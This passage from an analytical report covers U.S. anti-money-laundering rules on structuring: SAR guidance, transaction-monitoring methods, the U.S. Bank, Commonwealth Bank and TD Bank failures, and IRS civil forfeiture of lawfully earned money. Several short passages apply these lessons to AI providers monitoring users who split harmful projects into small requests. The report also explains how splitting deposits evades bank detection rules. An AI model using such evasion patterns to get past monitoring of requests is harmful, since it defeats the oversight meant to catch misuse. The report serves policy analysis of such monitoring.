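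Investigators already have a more targeted tool for part of this job. In 2025 agencies sent 1,065 requests through FinCEN to nearly 14,000 institutions, asking whether they held accounts for people reasonably suspected of laundering or terrorism. The requests covered 6,883 people or organisations and produced more than 64,000 matches. But the tool works only when investigators have a name. A customer who successfully splits deposits leaves no CTR, so unless the bank files a SAR, investigators may never have a reason to ask. The case for SARs is therefore stronger for structuring than for crimes that come to light in other ways.

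### The October 2025 guidance

FinCEN and the banking regulators issued *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) on 9 October to reduce defensive filing. It tells banks that a transaction at or near $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR. A bank has to file only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade reporting requirements. Banks must still design their programmes to detect structuring.

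The law firm WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* explains why the clarification was needed. Banks believed that regulators expected a SAR whenever several cash transactions added up to more than $10,000 in a day, so they reported restaurants and other small businesses that had ordinary reasons for making several deposits. Banks tend to drop customers who appear in many SARs, so some of these businesses may have lost their accounts.

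Under the guidance, banks also need not document why they decided not to file. FinCEN had encouraged such records but never required them. WilmerHale says that regulators nonetheless often demanded extensive records and questioned decisions that banks had not fully justified.

This change could affect how many reports banks file. In Takáts's model, not filing costs a bank nothing unless the government later finds laundering. If the bank had to spend $30 documenting each decision not to file, a $50 report would cost only $20 more than not filing. In the example above, the bank would then start reporting everything at a fine of about $2.7 million instead of $6.6 million. If documenting that decision cost more than filing a report, the bank would report everything even with no fine.

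Another answer in the guidance says that banks need not carry out a separate review of a customer after every SAR if their ordinary monitoring is reasonably designed to catch further activity. The expectation that they would do so developed over time from a suggestion FinCEN made in 2000, that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. FinCEN had meant to spare banks from filing repeatedly on the same customer.

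The Treasury made the changes mainly because low-value work takes staff away from serious threats. In announcing the guidance, FinCEN (2025) quoted Hurley as saying that SARs should give law enforcement useful information without "overwhelming the system with noise". WilmerHale, whose lawyers advise financial institutions, welcomed the changes as much-needed relief.

However, if a bank keeps no record of the cases it dismissed, an examiner will find it hard to tell careful judgement from neglect. An employee who wants to protect a good customer can also dismiss a case without leaving a written reason. The guidance may also change little in practice. It says that it does not alter any legal requirement, and the examiners' manual had already warned against assuming that two $9,900 deposits were structuring. Banks that filed defensively despite that warning will probably stop only if examiners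 stop penalising them for honest misjudgements. WilmerHale expects many banks to keep recording their decisions anyway, partly to check the quality of their own work.

Dropping the record would be a mistake in an AI approval rule. A short note on why a reviewer let a series of requests through would take little effort to write, and it might be the only way to discover later that the reviewer had helped someone split a large action.

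### The 2026 proposal to judge banks by effectiveness

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader change to how regulators judge banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. In the FinCEN announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had measured success by "the volume of paperwork". The proposal would separate flaws in a programme's design from flaws in how the bank carries it out. Banks would put more resources into higher risks, and examiners could not replace a bank's reasonable judgement with their own.

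The proposal replaced one from 2024 that was stricter about what banks had to build in advance. Scott Greytak of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, told Kharon that the new version leans towards punishing banks only for significant or systemic failures. In Takáts's terms, this lowers the expected penalty for missing a single case, so banks should have less reason to file defensively. Banks might also monitor less, which is the danger of setting fines too low.

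Effectiveness is also hard to judge. A bank that hears nothing after filing a SAR can't tell whether the report was useless or helped a case. Its regulator would have to rely on figures like those above, which measure very different things. If regulators settled on one number, such as the share of SARs that led to an inquiry, banks could raise it by reporting only the most obvious cases.

Other regulators can now take significant action against a bank independently, but they would have to notify and consult FinCEN first. Kharon reports that critics worry this would let a president's administration veto enforcement it disliked. The same risk would arise if one of several bodies overseeing an AI developer could stop the others from acting.

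The Federal Reserve did not join the April proposal but put forward a matching one in July. Under it, the Fed's supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures and give less attention to isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Regulators have continued to impose large penalties. In August FinCEN fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under that law.

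Comments on FinCEN's plan closed on 9 June. The plan was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. On 17 November FinCEN proposed a related change to banks' checks on their customers. The FDIC (2026), a banking regulator, welcomed the change and said the public would have 60 days to comment once the proposal appeared in the *Federal Register*.

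## Detecting split transactions, and why banks missed them

A bank can report a suspicious series of deposits only if it notices the series. No teller can remember what thousands of customers deposited last week, so large banks use software to search transactions and staff to judge the results. Even a well-run system has limits, because honest customers vastly outnumber launderers and each bank sees only its own accounts. But U.S. Bank, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and TD Bank also missed transactions more because of how they ran their systems than because of these limits.

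### From a deposit to an alert

*The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) describes the usual process, drawing on interviews with 63 specialists. Redhead worked on financial crime at HSBC for seven years. A bank's payment systems send records to the monitoring software, usually in daily, weekly or monthly batches. The software compares them with a set of patterns, called detection scenarios, and produces an alert when one matches. In the largest banks, up to three levels of staff then review the alert. Junior reviewers dismiss obvious mistakes, others examine the rest, and experienced investigators recommend whether to file a SAR. The software usually checks transactions after they happen, so it does not stop the deposit.

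The simplest scenario for structuring adds up a customer's cash over a rolling window. A bank might use this invented rule, which ignores deposits large enough to need a CTR:

> Alert if a customer makes two or more cash deposits within any seven days and they total more than $10,000.

The customer who deposits $6,000 every Tuesday and $5,000 every Wednesday would trigger this alert in the first week. A customer who deposits $9,000 every eighth day would not, and could deposit more than $400,000 a year. A longer window would catch that customer but would also flag many more honest shops. The shopkeeper who brings in $9,500 twice a week already triggers the seven-day rule every week. Many banks therefore set different limits for different groups of customers.

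Other software compares customers with their own past, or with similar customers. Suppose a café usually deposits $4,000 in cash a week, and the figure normally varies by about $500. A $9,000 week is $5,000 above the usual amount, ten times the normal variation, so the software produces an alert. It would ignore a shop that has always deposited $19,000 a week. A launderer can evade this method by opening an account and depositing $9,000 a week from the start, which then becomes the normal amount for that account. Redhead still considers such comparisons easier than searching for criminal patterns, since banks know their customers but don't really know what laundering looks like in their data. Most banks nevertheless rely mainly on fixed rules.

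Neither method works well when many people deposit cash for one beneficiary. Suppose 20 people each deposit $4,000 in cash into their own accounts and transfer $3,900 to the same company within a week. Each deposit is well below $10,000, and the company receives no cash. Network software treats accounts as points and transfers as lines between them. It can follow the lines back from the company and find that $78,000 arrived that week from 20 accounts that had just received cash.

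A person can write a rule for that pattern, but launderers can evade it by adding more layers of accounts or changing the timing. A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that learns such patterns from past cases. It starts by describing each account with a few numbers, such as the amount received and the number of senders. It then repeatedly updates each account's numbers using the numbers of the accounts that send money to it or receive money from it. After two rounds, an account's numbers also reflect accounts two transfers away, so the numbers for the company's account would include information about the cash deposits.

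### Why most alerts are wrong

Even an accurate rule produces mostly false alerts when the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. In an example with invented numbers, a bank has 10 million customers, and 1,000 of them (one in 10,000) structure deposits. The bank's rule catches 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Customers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Structuring | 1,000 | 900 |
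| Not structuring | 9,999,000 | 99,990 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,890 |

Only 900 of the 100,890 alerts are right, or about 0.9%. In general, if *p* is the share of customers who structure, *d* the share of them the rule catches and *f* the share of other customers it wrongly flags, then:

> Share of alerts that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Catching all 1,000 structurers instead of 900 would raise the share of alerts that are right only to 1%. Cutting wrong flags from 1% of honest customers to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%. Applying a second test with the same accuracy only to the flagged customers would leave 810 right alerts and about 1,000 wrong ones, so 45% would be right. That figure holds only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If one cash rule wrongly flags a busy shop, another probably will too, so a reviewer who asks the owner about her insurance may help more than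 another piece of software.

Real alerts are somewhat more reliable than the ones in the example, perhaps partly because banks search for many kinds of suspicious conduct, not just structuring. Redhead's interviewees most often estimated that 80 to 90% of alerts were false and that 2 to 10% led to a suspicion report. A report is only a suspicion, so these figures don't show how many alerts found a real crime. The interviewees estimated that 50 to 60% of alerts raised by branch staff led to reports. This rate is probably higher because tellers consider ordinary explanations before raising an alert.

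False alerts are expensive because people have to read them. At 20 minutes each, the 100,890 alerts in the example would take about 33,600 hours, or a year's work for 17 people. A bank can save most of that money by raising its limits so the software produces fewer alerts. It may never learn what it missed, because nobody reports laundered cash to the bank the way fraud victims usually report fraud.

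Banks can check for missed cases with below-threshold testing, in which investigators review a sample of activity that fell just short of triggering an alert. If much of it is suspicious, the threshold is too high. The same test would be useful for software that looks for split projects among AI requests. Such projects would probably be rare, so most alerts would concern innocent users, and a provider would face the same pressure as banks to reduce the number of alerts.

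### What one bank cannot see

Suppose a customer deposits $4,000 a week at each of ten banks. The deposits add up to more than $2 million a year, but each bank sees no more cash than the café brings in. A better rule at any one bank would not help much, because the evidence that distinguishes the customer from the café is in the other nine banks' records. The defendant in *Denemark*, who used 14 banks, would have posed the same problem for modern software.

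The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) tested how much more money laundering institutions could detect by working together. The Hub is the technology research arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Real payment records are confidential, so the team generated synthetic records that imitate them. These covered two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses with accounts at 29 institutions in six countries.

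The team then added laundering schemes that lasted up to 14 days. Some began with cash deposits below a reporting threshold and moved the money through one or more layers of accounts. Because the team had planted the schemes, it knew which accounts were involved and, unlike a real bank, could count how many each method found.

Aurora compared institutions that worked alone with institutions that pooled their data, either within one country or across all six. It also repeated the tests with privacy protection. The table shows false alerts relative to the number produced by fixed rules at institutions working alone.

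| Arrangement | Launderers found | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions alone, fixed rules | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| Institutions alone, machine learning | More than twice as many | About 40% fewer |
| Data pooled across countries, graph neural network | About 80% | More than 75% fewer |
| Data pooled within each country, with privacy protection | About 60% | Nearly 80% fewer |
| Data pooled across countries, with privacy protection | About 75% | About 80% fewer |
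| Data pooled within each country, model trained jointly across countries, with privacy protection | About 70% | More than 75% fewer |
| No pooled data, model trained jointly by all institutions | Slightly under 70% | About 40% fewer |

The Hub's headline result is that joint monitoring found up to three times as many launderers as isolated banks using fixed rules. The joint monitoring used both pooled data and machine learning, so the figure combines two improvements. Machine learning produced a large part of the gain even when institutions shared nothing. Pooling did more to reveal how the launderers were connected. Institutions that trained a model together without pooling their data found many individual launderers, but often missed the links between them.

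The test was also easier than the real task. Every institution recorded its data in the same format, with nothing missing, and the laundering patterns did not change. Real launderers would change their methods once they learned what the software looked for.

A later test, the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, produced more modest results. The Hub and the Bank of England generated a year of data for a country modelled on the United Kingdom, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions. They added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types and tested whether the operator of a payment system, which sees transfers between all its member banks, could help those banks find illicit accounts.

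The operator found 39% of the illicit accounts on its own, and the banks found 44% on their own. When the banks also used the operator's findings, they found 12% more accounts, which would raise their share by about five percentage points, to about 49%. The improvement was 26% for types of scheme absent from the models' training data, and the operator's analysis doubled accuracy for some complex schemes. The overall gain is useful but much smaller than the tripling in Aurora.

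Hertha's figures also depend on how common laundering is. About 1% of the accounts in its training data were illicit, which the team considered realistic, and every model flagged 1% of accounts. If the test data had the same proportion, 44% of the banks' flags were correct. If only one account in 10,000 were illicit and the error rates stayed the same, a system covering 10 million accounts would produce about 440 correct flags and 56,600 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

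A payment system also does not process cash handed to a teller. Its operator can spot 20 accounts sending money to one company, but not ten cash deposits that stay in the accounts where they were made. To find those, banks would also have to pool their records of cash deposits, as the institutions in Aurora did.

According to its *Project Aurora* web page, last updated in July 2025, the BIS Innovation Hub planned a second phase of the project with real-world trials. The Hub also asked for case studies of privacy technology already in use and planned a workshop on them in Stockholm that October.

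### Privacy and the legal ways to share

The main objection to joint monitoring is that it searches everyone's payments to find a few criminals. Payment records can reveal a person's illnesses, religion and politics. False alerts could also do more damage, because one that now affects a customer at a single bank could lead every bank to refuse that customer. Banks already drop customers who cost too much to check. According to the BIS Innovation Hub, a director of one large institution told a financial supervisor that a single manual review wipes out the economic benefit of an ordinary customer.

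Aurora tried several technical protections. The team wanted to use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer analyse data without decrypting it, on all the data, but the encrypted records were too large to process even with 70 gigabytes of memory. It therefore encrypted only identifying details and added random noise to the rest. In the arrangement without pooled data, the team used federated learning, in which each institution trained the model on its own records and shared only the resulting changes to the model.

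None of these methods makes people anonymous. Someone with the key can decrypt an account number, outside information can sometimes identify a person despite the noise, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct records from the changes to a model. Even with better technology, somebody must eventually learn whose account the software flagged in order to investigate it.

United States law allows some narrower kinds of information sharing. Registered institutions can share voluntarily with each other, and investigators can request information about named suspects, but both depend on somebody already having a suspicion. A customer who divides cash evenly among ten banks may not give any of them a reason to ask.

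Other countries have gone further. Redhead describes partnerships in which banks and investigators exchange intelligence, and a joint monitoring company that Dutch banks were developing. He thinks a system run by a public body would probably work better than one run by banks, because it would deliver intelligence directly to investigators and avoid some of the legal problems of private data pools. But a public system would also let the state see everyone's payments, which strengthens the privacy objection.

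In Hertha, the operator analyses payment records it already handles and warns each bank about suspicious accounts. The bank combines the warning with what it knows about the customer and decides whether to file a report. This compromise shares much less data than a central database would, which may be why it produced only a modest improvement.

### U.S. Bank matches its alerts to its staff

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank, one of the country's largest banks, limited its monitoring. From at least 2009 until 2014, the bank set its software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. It also capped alerts from the six detection scenarios that produced the most. Under such a cap, whether a customer's deposits trigger an alert can depend on how many other customers looked more suspicious that month.

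The caps let the bank employ fewer investigators. In 2012 it had 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. Its anti-money-laundering officer had warned in 2009 that the staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that the bank would have to review more alerts.

The bank knew from its below-threshold tests that it was missing suspicious transactions. In November 2011 its staff found that, over the previous year, an average of half the transactions reviewed in these tests had led to a SAR. At most banks, only 2 to 10% of ordinary alerts lead to a report, so the bank was ignoring some of its most promising cases. Some employees wanted to lower the limits, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead.

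Another setting prevented an account that had triggered an alert from triggering a new one for 90 days, however suspicious its activity looked. This makes structuring especially hard to detect, because repetition is often the main evidence. A review of three sample scenarios found that the setting had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth investigating.

The bank also hid the caps from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervised it. The OCC had repeatedly warned the bank not to base its monitoring on its staffing levels. When new managers arrived in 2012, their predecessors told them that regulators knew about the practice and had at least tacitly approved it. The chief compliance officer removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. In a 2013 memo, the anti-money-laundering officer described the programme as an attempt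 to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC.

When the bank later reviewed part of the period, it filed more than 2,000 late SARs on transactions worth over $700 million. FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty, with $70 million going to the Treasury and other payments covering the rest. The OCC (2018) announced a $75 million penalty. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations.

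U.S. Bank had too little incentive to fix the gap in its monitoring. The reporting rule was clear, and the bank could tell from its own monitoring that it was missing cases, but fixing this meant hiring people. An AI provider that pays for the review of its own alerts could also save money by hiring too few reviewers. An outside inspector would need to see the alerts the provider suppressed as well as those it reviewed.

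### Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines

Commonwealth Bank of Australia failed mainly at detection. In 2012 the bank began installing machines that counted cash and credited it to an account immediately. A customer could deposit up to A$20,000 at a time, as many times a day as they liked, without meeting a teller.

Between November 2012 and September 2015, Commonwealth Bank failed to report 53,506 machine deposits on time. Each had reached the A$10,000 reporting threshold, and together they were worth about A$625 million. The bank had introduced a new code for some machine deposits, and nobody had set the reporting software to search for it. To catch these deposits, the software only had to compare each one with the threshold, without adding deposits together or judging a customer's behaviour.

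AUSTRAC sued the bank in 2017 and described how criminal groups had used the machines, partly by keeping deposits below A$10,000. Those smaller deposits did not require a cash report, so the missing code does not explain why the bank was slow to respond to them. The bank's monitoring software should have caught them, but it had not worked as intended on 778,370 accounts for periods of up to three years. The bank also reported 149 suspicious matters late or not at all.

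In June 2018 the Federal Court approved the A$700 million penalty that AUSTRAC and the bank had agreed on. Incentives probably played some part, because the bank had installed the machines without properly assessing how launderers might use them. But there is no sign that it did anything like U.S. Bank, which stopped a test because of the results.

### TD Bank leaves most transactions unmonitored

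When TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024, it admitted the facts in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which describes failures in both detection and incentives. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank's software did not monitor 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, which were 92% of its transactions by number and 74% by value. These included most checks, transfers between TD accounts and all domestic transfers through the automated system that American banks use for payments such as wages.

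Some of the monitoring that did exist was ineffective. In 2020 the bank added Zelle, a person-to-person payment service, to two existing scenarios. These produced an alert only when a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but TD's personal customers could send no more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days. The following year, executives made the technically true statement to the OCC that the bank monitored Zelle with scenarios.

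Around 2011, the bank had also switched off several scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them and turn them back on, but they stayed off until late 2022. During that time, one laundering group deposited more than $122 million in cash into a single business account without triggering an alert. One of the disabled scenarios would have produced about 161 alerts on that account.

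TD's executives knew about the U.S. Bank case. The official in charge of Bank Secrecy Act compliance told a committee that TD tested below its thresholds, whereas U.S. Bank had ignored or discontinued such tests. But by the start of 2018, TD had effectively stopped testing too. Over the next five years it tested only one of about 40 scenarios.

TD's biggest launderer, Da Ying Sze, barely needed to split his cash. He moved about $474 million through the bank between 2018 and 2021, sometimes depositing more than $1 million in a day. He used accounts in other people's names and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. The bank filed CTRs on his deposits, but in 564 of them, covering about $413 million, it failed to name him as the person who brought the cash.

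In July 2020, a camera at a New York branch recorded Sze handling a $372,000 cash transaction while an account holder sat in the background. The CTR listed the account holders as the people who conducted it. TD's system filled in their details automatically, and staff regularly left them there. An investigator who searched the reports for Sze's name would have missed these transactions. The mistake also undermines the aggregation rule, because deposits that one person makes into several accounts look unrelated if the bank records a different depositor each time.

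Branch staff could see what was happening. One employee asked how Sze's activity was "not money laundering", and a colleague replied "oh it 100% is". Some staff warned the investigators, who were understaffed and had a backlog. In August 2020 a manager allowed the investigators to tell branches that they need not send more warnings about certain customers unless the activity changed or continued beyond 60 days. Like U.S. Bank's 90-day setting, this policy discarded evidence because it was repetitive. Several employees also took it to mean that the bank accepted the activity.

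Another scheme split money into small withdrawals. Five TD employees opened accounts for launderers, often for a bribe, and issued dozens of debit cards for some of the accounts. People in Colombia then used the cards to take about $39 million from cash machines in 194,940 withdrawals of about $200 each. Withdrawals that small look ordinary one at a time, but a TD team had spotted the wider pattern by April 2019. It found 74 accounts with similarities such as shared addresses and opening dates, and recommended changes. TD made none of them over the next 18 months, partly because it worried about the effect on customers and the need for more staff.

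Cost was behind many of these decisions. TD expected each department's budget to stay flat from year to year. It spent less on its American anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, although its profits rose by about 26%. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) finds that TD knowingly spent about a tenth of what its peers did, or less. The order also finds that TD failed to file SARs on about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings that went beyond its guilty plea.

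TD agreed to pay a criminal fine of $1.43 billion, forfeit $452.4 million and pay FinCEN $1.3 billion, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). The OCC and the Federal Reserve imposed penalties of $450 million and $123.5 million, which count towards the other amounts. The bank also accepted five years of probation and outside monitors.

These penalties were much larger than the $37.5 million TD paid in 2013 for failing to report about $900 million in suspicious activity connected to a Florida fraud. In the following years, TD kept its monitoring budget flat and left known gaps open. Takáts's model predicts that a bank will behave this way when the expected fine is too low.

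## Seizures of lawfully earned money

While U.S. Bank was capping its alerts, the IRS was using other banks' reports of suspicious deposits to seize the money in customers' accounts. Much of the money came from restaurants, shops and other small businesses that investigators never linked to any other crime.

The structuring offence covers people who earned their money lawfully because it depends on why a customer avoided a report, not on where the money came from. Randy Sowers, a Maryland dairy farmer, described one case at a February 2015 congressional hearing, published as the House Ways and Means Committee's *Protecting Small Businesses from IRS Abuse* (2017). His wife once took $12,000 in cash to the bank after a festival. The teller told her to keep the next deposit under $10,000 to save filling out a form, and she followed the advice. Sowers said most of their deposits would have been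 below $10,000 anyway. But if she held back any cash to spare the teller a form, she acted to prevent a report, which is all the offence requires. The government seized more than $60,000, and the couple gave up $29,000 to settle the case.

### How a seizure worked

Civil forfeiture lets the government take property linked to an offence without convicting its owner, or even charging anyone. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, describes the usual steps in structuring cases:

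1. A task force of federal, state and local officers searched banks' reports for signs of structuring.
2. An agent listed the customer's transactions in a sworn statement. A federal prosecutor reviewed it, and a judge decided whether there was probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for believing that a crime may have occurred. The customer did not take part.
3. The agent served the warrant on the bank and seized the money.
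4. Agents tried to interview the owner, usually on the same day.
5. The IRS sent the owner a notice. The owner could file a claim to contest the case, or a petition that accepted the accusation and asked for some of the money back. An owner who did neither lost the money.
6. If the owner filed a claim, prosecutors had 90 days to bring a forfeiture case in court. There they had to prove that structuring was more likely than not.

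The government therefore had the burden of proof, but only if the owner contested the seizure. To do that, the owner had to meet the deadline and usually pay a lawyer, often after the seizure had taken the business's working cash.

The government never had to prove willfulness to forfeit the money, even after *Ratzlaf*, because that case concerned criminal penalties and forfeiture required only a violation of the structuring section itself. The current forfeiture section of Title 31 of the U.S. Code likewise covers any property "involved in a violation" of the structuring law.

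Judges mostly saw evidence of a pattern of transactions. TIGTA examined the warrant applications or similar documents in 235 investigations. 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86% listed transactions on consecutive days. In 40%, agents had also interviewed bank staff, who might remember a customer taking back cash to stay under the limit. But 29% included some transactions above $10,000, which suggests the customer was not trying to avoid reports. Agents used an interview with the owner to support only six of the 235 documents.

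The later interviews supplied the evidence of knowledge and intent that the government needed for forfeiture. In 110 of the 229 interviews that TIGTA reviewed, agents told owners about the seizure only at the end, and in another 60 they did not mention it. They told only five owners beforehand about rights such as the right to remain silent.

### Carole Hinders and the Hirsch brothers

Carole Hinders owned Mrs. Lady's, a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa, for 38 years. In May 2013 the IRS seized $32,820.56 from its bank account, according to Judge Colloton's opinion for the Eighth Circuit. Hinders told a reporter that she deposited less than $10,000 at a time because the restaurant rarely took in more than that in a day. She did not know what structuring was when the IRS came to her door, according to Iowa Public Radio's *When the government charges your property with a crime not you*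 (2014).

A civil forfeiture case is formally against the property, so this one is called *United States v. Thirty-Two Thousand Eight Hundred Twenty Dollars & Fifty-Six Cents* (2015). Prosecutors filed it in October 2013, and the court dismissed it at their request in January 2015. Hinders got her money back on 4 February, more than 20 months after the seizure. A congressman told the House hearing that by then she had closed the restaurant because she could not afford to keep it open.

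The court dismissed the case "without prejudice", which left the government free to bring it again. No court had decided whether Hinders had structured her deposits. A law passed in 2000 makes the government pay the legal costs of owners who "substantially prevail" in forfeiture cases, but the Eighth Circuit held that Hinders had not. She therefore received neither costs nor interest, according to Justia's *United States v. Hinders* (2016). Another federal court was more sympathetic to the property owner Lyndon McLellan. The judge thought losing the right to seek costs would seriously harm an owner's legal position, according to the Institute for Justice (2016), a law firm that represents property owners.

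Jeff Hirsch and his two brothers supplied convenience stores on Long Island with candy, snacks and other goods. Their customers often paid in cash. On 21 May 2012 the government took about $446,000 from their company's account, according to the Institute for Justice's *Long Island Forfeiture*. Hirsch told the House hearing that he learned of the seizure from a bank teller. He invited the detective named on the seizure letter to inspect the business, but the detective refused and told him to contact a lawyer.

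The brothers hired forensic accountants, who examined a year and a half of the company's books and found nothing wrong, but the government still kept the money. To stay in business, the brothers cut their stock, cashed in a $50,000 savings certificate and asked suppliers for more credit. They also spent about $60,000 on lawyers and accountants.

In January 2015, two years and eight months after the seizure, the government agreed to return everything, but the brothers had to give up any claim to interest. They were still waiting for the money when Hirsch testified three weeks later. They eventually got it back.

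### The 2017 audit

To check how typical such cases were, TIGTA took a random sample from 431 closed investigations in which the IRS had used civil forfeiture, mainly for structuring, between fiscal years 2012 and 2014. The sample contained 301 cases after TIGTA dropped five as unsuitable.

| What the files showed | Investigations |
|---|---|
| Lawful source and no evidence of another offence | 231 |
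| Lawful source, but tax violations | 21 |
| Illegal source or other illegal activity | 26 |
| Source unclear | 23 |
| Total | 301 |

The money had a lawful source in 252 (91%) of the 278 cases that the auditors could classify. Most of these cases involved businesses. The government kept $17.1 million from the 231 cases with no evidence of an offence other than structuring. Only one of the 252 owners took the case to a judge's decision, and she won because prosecutors had missed the 90-day deadline.

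The 231 owners may still have been guilty of structuring. Across the whole sample, 141 of the 229 owners whose interviews TIGTA reviewed knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted to staying under $10,000. The audit also cannot rule out tax evasion, because in most of the 231 cases there was no sign that investigators had looked for it. The IRS said its forfeiture programme existed to disrupt criminal enterprises, but it had evidence of a crime other than structuring in only about one in six of the cases TIGTA could classify.

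The IRS also had reason to doubt some of the accusations of structuring. In 54 cases, owners offered explanations that the auditors found reasonable, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash they could carry. The auditors found evidence in only 11 of those cases that agents had considered the explanation.

The share of money the government kept varied widely by office. In the sampled cases where TIGTA could make the comparison, the government kept about 5% of the suspected structured funds in Chicago's cases and 48% in Newark's. TIGTA concluded that results seemed to depend less on the facts than on how much risk an owner would take in fighting the government.

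The Institute for Justice, which represented Hinders and the Hirsches, had published its own figures two years earlier in *Seize First, Question Later* (Carpenter and Salzman 2015). Using IRS records, the report found that the IRS had seized more than $242 million for suspected structuring in over 2,500 cases from 2005 to 2012. Robert Johnson, one of the institute's lawyers, told the House hearing that the IRS never forfeited $116 million of this money and that in a third of the cases it had recorded no suspicion of any other crime.

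That third is much lower than TIGTA's 91%, but the Institute counted what agents suspected, TIGTA counted what the files supported, and the two covered different periods. The Institute campaigns against civil forfeiture, but its figures came from the IRS, and the government's own auditors later found the problem to be worse.

### The government's reasons

The IRS's main defence was that it had followed the law. As Richard Weber, who led its criminal investigation branch, pointed out in his reply to the auditors, the Bank Secrecy Act does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money (Accounting Today, *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*).

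The IRS also had a reason to care about lawful businesses. Its commissioner, John Koskinen, told the House hearing that small and medium-sized businesses underreport more income than any other group, and that some split deposits to keep the IRS from seeing how much cash they take in. In 39 of the interviews TIGTA reviewed, the owners admitted wanting to hide their transactions from the government. An ordinary tax audit would have been the obvious response, but TIGTA found evidence of one in only five of the 301 cases.

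Agents seized accounts before speaking to owners because a warning would have given the owners time to move the money. This is a good reason to freeze an account at once, but it does not justify holding the money for years after the owner has explained the deposits. An AI provider that suspects a user of splitting a project might likewise have to suspend the user before asking questions, but it could then hear the user's explanation within days.

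Koskinen also said that nobody claimed the property in 60% of seizures, which he took as a sign that the owners were criminals. But contesting a seizure could cost more than the amount seized. At the same hearing, Representative Pat Meehan said that half of structuring seizures were for less than $34,000, and the Hirsches had spent almost twice that on professional fees.

Owners also had to consider the risk of prosecution. Andrew Clyde, a Georgia gun dealer, testified that the IRS seized $940,313 from his company in 2013. The government offered to return all but $325,000 and wrote that it would not dispute his claim that he had earned the cash legitimately. Clyde said it also warned him that the dispute could become a criminal case. He refused the offer but gave up $50,000 three days before the trial.

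Koskinen agreed that threatening prosecution to gain leverage in a civil case would be unethical, and said he did not think an IRS agent had done so. TIGTA later found at least 37 cases in which a promise not to prosecute appeared to be part of the bargain, but it could not tell whether the government had raised possible charges solely to win the civil case.

Money may have influenced the task forces too. State and local agencies that helped with a case could ask for a share of the proceeds. They received $24.6 million of the $57.5 million forfeited from civil structuring seizures made in fiscal years 2012 to 2015. Koskinen said the law forbids the IRS to judge its employees by how much they collect. But Johnson testified that local police officers on the task forces often wrote the sworn statements, and their departments could benefit directly.

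### New limits in 2014, 2015 and 2019

On 17 October 2014 the IRS stopped seizing lawfully earned money solely for structuring, unless there were "exceptional circumstances" and a senior official approved. Koskinen said the IRS had changed its policy after finding that prosecutors and judges in different districts treated the same conduct differently. Eight days after the change, the *New York Times* published an investigation into the seizures.

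The exception could cover many cases. As an example of an exceptional case, Koskinen described someone who regularly deposited $8,000 or $9,000 over a long period. Johnson objected that nearly all the cases he saw involved a long pattern of deposits. TIGTA reviewed all 28 structuring investigations with seizures in fiscal year 2015 and found five in which the government's actions were inconsistent with the policy. In three more, it found no evidence that the IRS had complied.

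The Justice Department adopted its own limits on 31 March 2015, which applied to all its lawyers regardless of which agency brought the case. Under the department's *Attorney General Restricts Use of Asset Forfeiture in Structuring Offenses*, prosecutors who had not filed criminal charges needed probable cause of another federal crime before seeking a warrant. A US attorney or a senior official in Washington could personally approve an exception for a "compelling law enforcement interest". Prosecutors also had to file a case within 150 days or return the money.

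In July 2019 Congress wrote a stricter version of the IRS policy into law. The IRS may use civil forfeiture for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime. The law makes no exception for unusual circumstances, and the IRS cannot repeal it.

The law also gives owners a quick hearing. The IRS normally has 30 days to find and notify them, and they then have 30 days to request a hearing. The IRS must return the money unless, within another 30 days, a court hears both sides and finds probable cause of structuring and of the link to another crime. The court can extend this last deadline if either side asks. Without extensions, an owner in the Hirsches' position would have a ruling within about three months.

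Ginsburg's shopkeeper, who splits her deposits because she fears an audit, is therefore safe from this kind of seizure if she has paid her taxes. But she is still guilty of structuring. If she is convicted, the court must order her to forfeit the money involved, even though she earned it lawfully. The 2019 limits also apply only to the IRS. Koskinen had told Congress that other agencies, including the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, could seize property too. For those agencies, the main restraint was the Justice Department's policy, which the department can change without Congress's approval.

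### Refunds and enforcement since

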